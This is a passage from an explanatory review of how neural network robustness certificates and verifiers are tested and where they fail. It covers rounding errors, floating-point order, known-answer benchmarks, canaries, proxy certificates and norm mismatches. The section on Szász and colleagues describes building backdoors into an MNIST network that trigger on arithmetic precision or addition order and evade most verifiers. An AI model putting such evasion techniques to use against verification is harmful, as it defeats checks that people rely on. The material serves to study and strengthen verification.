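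Rounded interval arithmetic solves the problem by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. After every operation, the program rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between them. In the example, the first sum lies between 16,777,218 and 16,777,220. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves a score between 2 and 4, and dividing by √2 gives a radius between 1.41 and 2.83. The program reports the lower bound, 1.41, which is safe because it is below the true distance of 2.12. The reported radius is a third smaller than the true distance here, but in double precision the sum would be exact and the loss negligible.

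Jin and colleagues prove that this method gives a sound radius whenever the original formula is sound and every operation in it has such an interval version. With the corrected radii, their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers fell to 0% in every dimension under both criteria. They demonstrated the method only for linear classifiers and left its use in neural network verifiers to future work.

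Rounding errors in the thirteenth decimal place hardly matter for a radius that ends well short of the decision boundary. They also hardly matter for t(x)/ρ*, where a false claim almost always comes from the direction of the search. Rounding matters most for certificates that extend right up to the boundary.

### The verified network and the deployed network

The classifier also rounds. At the input (16,777,216, −0.25), the example's exact score is −0.25, but single precision gives 0. A correct bound on the exact classifier can therefore be wrong for the program users run.

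*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one. It focuses on the order of additions, which doesn't affect the result in exact arithmetic but can in floating-point arithmetic. That order depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed together.

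Szász and colleagues construct a unit that adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a large number ω, which is 16,777,216 in single precision. If the machine adds the terms in that order, every step is exact and the result is 512. If it starts with ω, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Interval arithmetic in the first order gives an interval containing only 512, so it does not contain the 0 that a machine using the second order would produce. They prove that the interval always contains the exact result, and that it also contains the deployed network's result if both are computed in the same order and at the same precision. If the order is different or unpredictable, the deployed network's result may fall outside the interval.

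Szász and colleagues built units like this into an MNIST network as triggers for a backdoor. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a trigger was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. The triggers depended on how the machine did its arithmetic, not on the image. Two backdoors reacted to 32-bit or 64-bit precision, and three others to the order of additions. They ran the order-based backdoors in eight environments, combining two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then gave the networks to eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations.

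| Backdoor | Environments in which it was active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | the precision it was designed for | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest (512 ones) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

None of the verifiers was practically sound by this test. Szász and colleagues argue that missing the hardest backdoor should count as a failure because nobody can easily list all the orders a complex system might use. But this failure is less alarming than the other two, since the backdoor never activated in any environment they tried. All the networks were deliberately made malicious, so the results do not show how often ordinary rounding makes a certificate false on an honestly trained network.

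Running an attack test on the deployed program has an advantage here, because the results include whatever rounding that program does. But the test covers only the environment in which it runs. With one library on a GPU, the easiest backdoor was active for single images and inactive for batches of ten, so a tester who used batches of ten to save time would have seen the network behave normally. Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, but they expect one to need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed and known order of operations.

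### Test cases with a known answer

Test cases with known answers avoid the uncertainty that a failed attack leaves. SoundnessBench contains cases with planted counterexamples, for which the correct answer is "not robust", and these expose verifiers that wrongly certify robustness. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriStress-GT, which generates cases whose correct answer is "robust".

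One of its constructions uses pairs of ReLU units whose inputs are

z₁ = w·(x − x₀) + γ and z₂ = −w·(x − x₀) + γ,

where x₀ is the original input and γ is positive. The two always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. The network sets the correct class's score to the smallest of these larger values over all pairs and every other score to 0. The correct class therefore wins for every possible input. The case is still difficult for a verifier that bounds each unit separately, because each unit can be zero on its own, and such a verifier must allow for both being zero at once.

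Another way to build a test is to compute the exact maximum-norm radius of a small network by mixed-integer optimisation and then run a verifier on a slightly smaller radius, such as 0.999 times the exact value. This checks whether the verifier correctly handles cases very close to the boundary.

Troxell and colleagues generated 225 robust cases and ran five verifiers on them.

| Verifier | Certified robust | Wrongly reported not robust | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
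|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They attribute many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerances, the small errors a solver accepts when checking a constraint. Several verifiers failed this way at 0.999 times the exact radius. A false "not robust" answer is more a nuisance than a danger, because the user loses a valid certificate but does not rely on an invalid one.

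"Robust" was the right answer in all 225 of these cases, so they could not reveal the more dangerous mistake, a false "robust". Troxell and colleagues found a false "robust" in a separate test with radii larger than the exact one. A verifier has to check every rival class, but in one popular verifier a preliminary routine apparently returned only the result for the last rival it checked. If class 3 could win but the last class on the list could not, the routine could report that the network was robust. The developers accepted a fix that makes the routine report a counterexample as soon as it finds one and certify robustness only after ruling out every rival. An ordinary attack could also have exposed this bug if it had found the perturbation towards class 3.

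Some labels are more secure than others. For 172 of the 225 cases, robustness follows from a written proof about the construction. Another 31 depend on the optimisation solver that computed the exact radius, which has its own tolerances. The remaining 22 use polynomial networks. For these, Troxell and colleagues ran a numerical search from 50 random starting points and kept the case if the search found no boundary point inside the region, which doesn't prove that there is none. If a verifier's result contradicts one of these labels, running the network on the reported counterexample would help settle which is correct.

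### Canaries inside certified radii

Jung and Szyller also tested two certified defences for CIFAR-10 using canaries, which are training images they had deliberately mislabelled. They attacked each canary within its own certified radius.

No attack restored the original label within a positive certified radius, either with randomized smoothing or with CROWN-IBP, which trains a network so that bounds on its output are easy to compute. With larger budgets, the same kind of attack succeeded on 23% to 32% of the canaries whose wrong label the network had learned, so the attack itself worked. The certified radii were also much smaller for canaries than for ordinary images. When 1% of the training images were canaries, the average Euclidean radius under smoothing was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images. For CROWN-IBP, the average radii in the maximum norm were 0.0090 and 0.0459.

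The zero is some evidence against large errors in the code, but it is not a strict test of the certificates. The attack used 20 gradient steps, and only a return to the original label counted as a success, although a change to any third class would also break the certificate. It could not have found rounding errors of the kind that Jin and colleagues exploited. The CROWN-IBP radii could also be smaller than the largest the method could certify, because Jung and Szyller tested only certain multiples of 1/255 and reported the largest one that passed. For example, a canary that the method could certify up to 2.9/255 would get a radius of 2/255.

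About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a radius of zero, so the method could not certify even 1/255. A successful attack on one of these images does not refute any claim. The number of violations alone doesn't show how many such images there were, so a report should also give the number of images with a positive radius.

### Certificates that allow some errors

Some newer certificates allow some violations. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the many noisy evaluations of randomized smoothing with a "proxy certificate", which adds noise to the input once, runs the network and approves the prediction if the predicted class's score is above a threshold. By default, the method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though a perturbation has changed the answer.

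They set the threshold with a few hundred unlabelled images, running the full smoothing certificate on each. Only images that fail the full certificate can lead to a false approval. The threshold must be high enough that

(1 + number of failing images that the proxy approves) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/τ),

where n is the number of images, α is the permitted error rate, r is the radius and τ is the standard deviation of the noise. The right-hand side is smaller than α to allow for an attacker who moves the input by up to r. With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and τ = 0.5, it is 2.7%, so the proxy may approve at most 12 failing images out of 500. At r = 0.75 it is 0.08%. Even with no failing image approved, the left-hand side would be 1/501, or 0.2%, so the proxy can approve nothing at that radius.

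On ImageNet at r = 0.14, the proxy approved 56.11% of the images and the full certificate approved 70.06%. The certification step needed one network evaluation instead of 1,950. The measured false-approval rate was 2.29%. With a vision transformer at r = 0, the rate was 5.79%, above the cap. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that the cap holds on average over many calibration sets, so the rate for a single set can exceed it slightly.

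These rates evidently count every approval that the full certificate would have refused, whether or not an attack could change the answer. In an experiment on news articles at r = 0, the proxy approved all the texts and the full certificate approved 98.5% of them. The reported rate was the difference, 1.5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues also ran a PGD attack designed for smoothed classifiers and report that the error rate stayed below the permitted level.

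A single successful attack doesn't refute such a certificate, so an attack test has to compare the rate of false approvals with the cap. Any violations the attacks miss make the measured rate too low. If attacks find false approvals on 3% of the inputs but miss half of the false approvals, the true rate is 6%, which breaks the 5% guarantee even though the measured rate is below the cap.

The cap also limits false approvals as a share of all inputs, not just approved ones, which can mislead a user who sees only approvals. On the news articles, with up to five inserted words or word fragments, the proxy approved 4.5% of the texts, and false approvals made up 3.3% of all texts. The guarantee therefore held even though nearly three quarters of the approvals lacked the support of the full certificate.

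### When the attack and the certificate use different norms

An attack tests a certificate directly only if both measure perturbations in the same way. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) studies language models that classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. The attacker can directly set only some traffic features, such as packet sizes and port numbers, and can change each by at most ε on a normalised scale, which is a maximum-norm budget. The certificate comes from randomized smoothing on the same features but gives a Euclidean radius.

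If each of k features changes by at most ε, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most ε√k. One of Li's datasets has 14 such features, so a limit of 0.05 per feature keeps the length to at most 0.187. Any certified Euclidean radius of at least 0.187 covers every attack within that limit. Across two datasets and several settings, 55% to 100% of test samples had both a correct prediction and a large enough radius.

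Li warns that the method does not give a full maximum-norm certificate against the attacks under study, whose budgets include 0.15 and 0.30. With 14 features, perturbations within these two budgets can have Euclidean lengths of up to 0.56 and 1.12. Li estimates the radius from 200 noisy copies, and with noise of standard deviation 0.25, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 0.46. At that noise level, no sample can be certified against the whole 0.15 budget.

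An attack with a budget of 0.15 per feature can refute a certified radius of 0.45, but only if the tester measures the Euclidean length of each successful perturbation. A successful perturbation that changes all 14 features by 0.15 has a length of 0.56, which is outside the radius and so doesn't contradict the certificate. One that changes only four features by 0.15 has a length of 0.30 and shows that the certificate is false. Without these lengths, the attack success rate is only a rough consistency check. A high rate may be compatible with correct certificates, and a low rate may come from perturbations that covered only a small part of the certified region.
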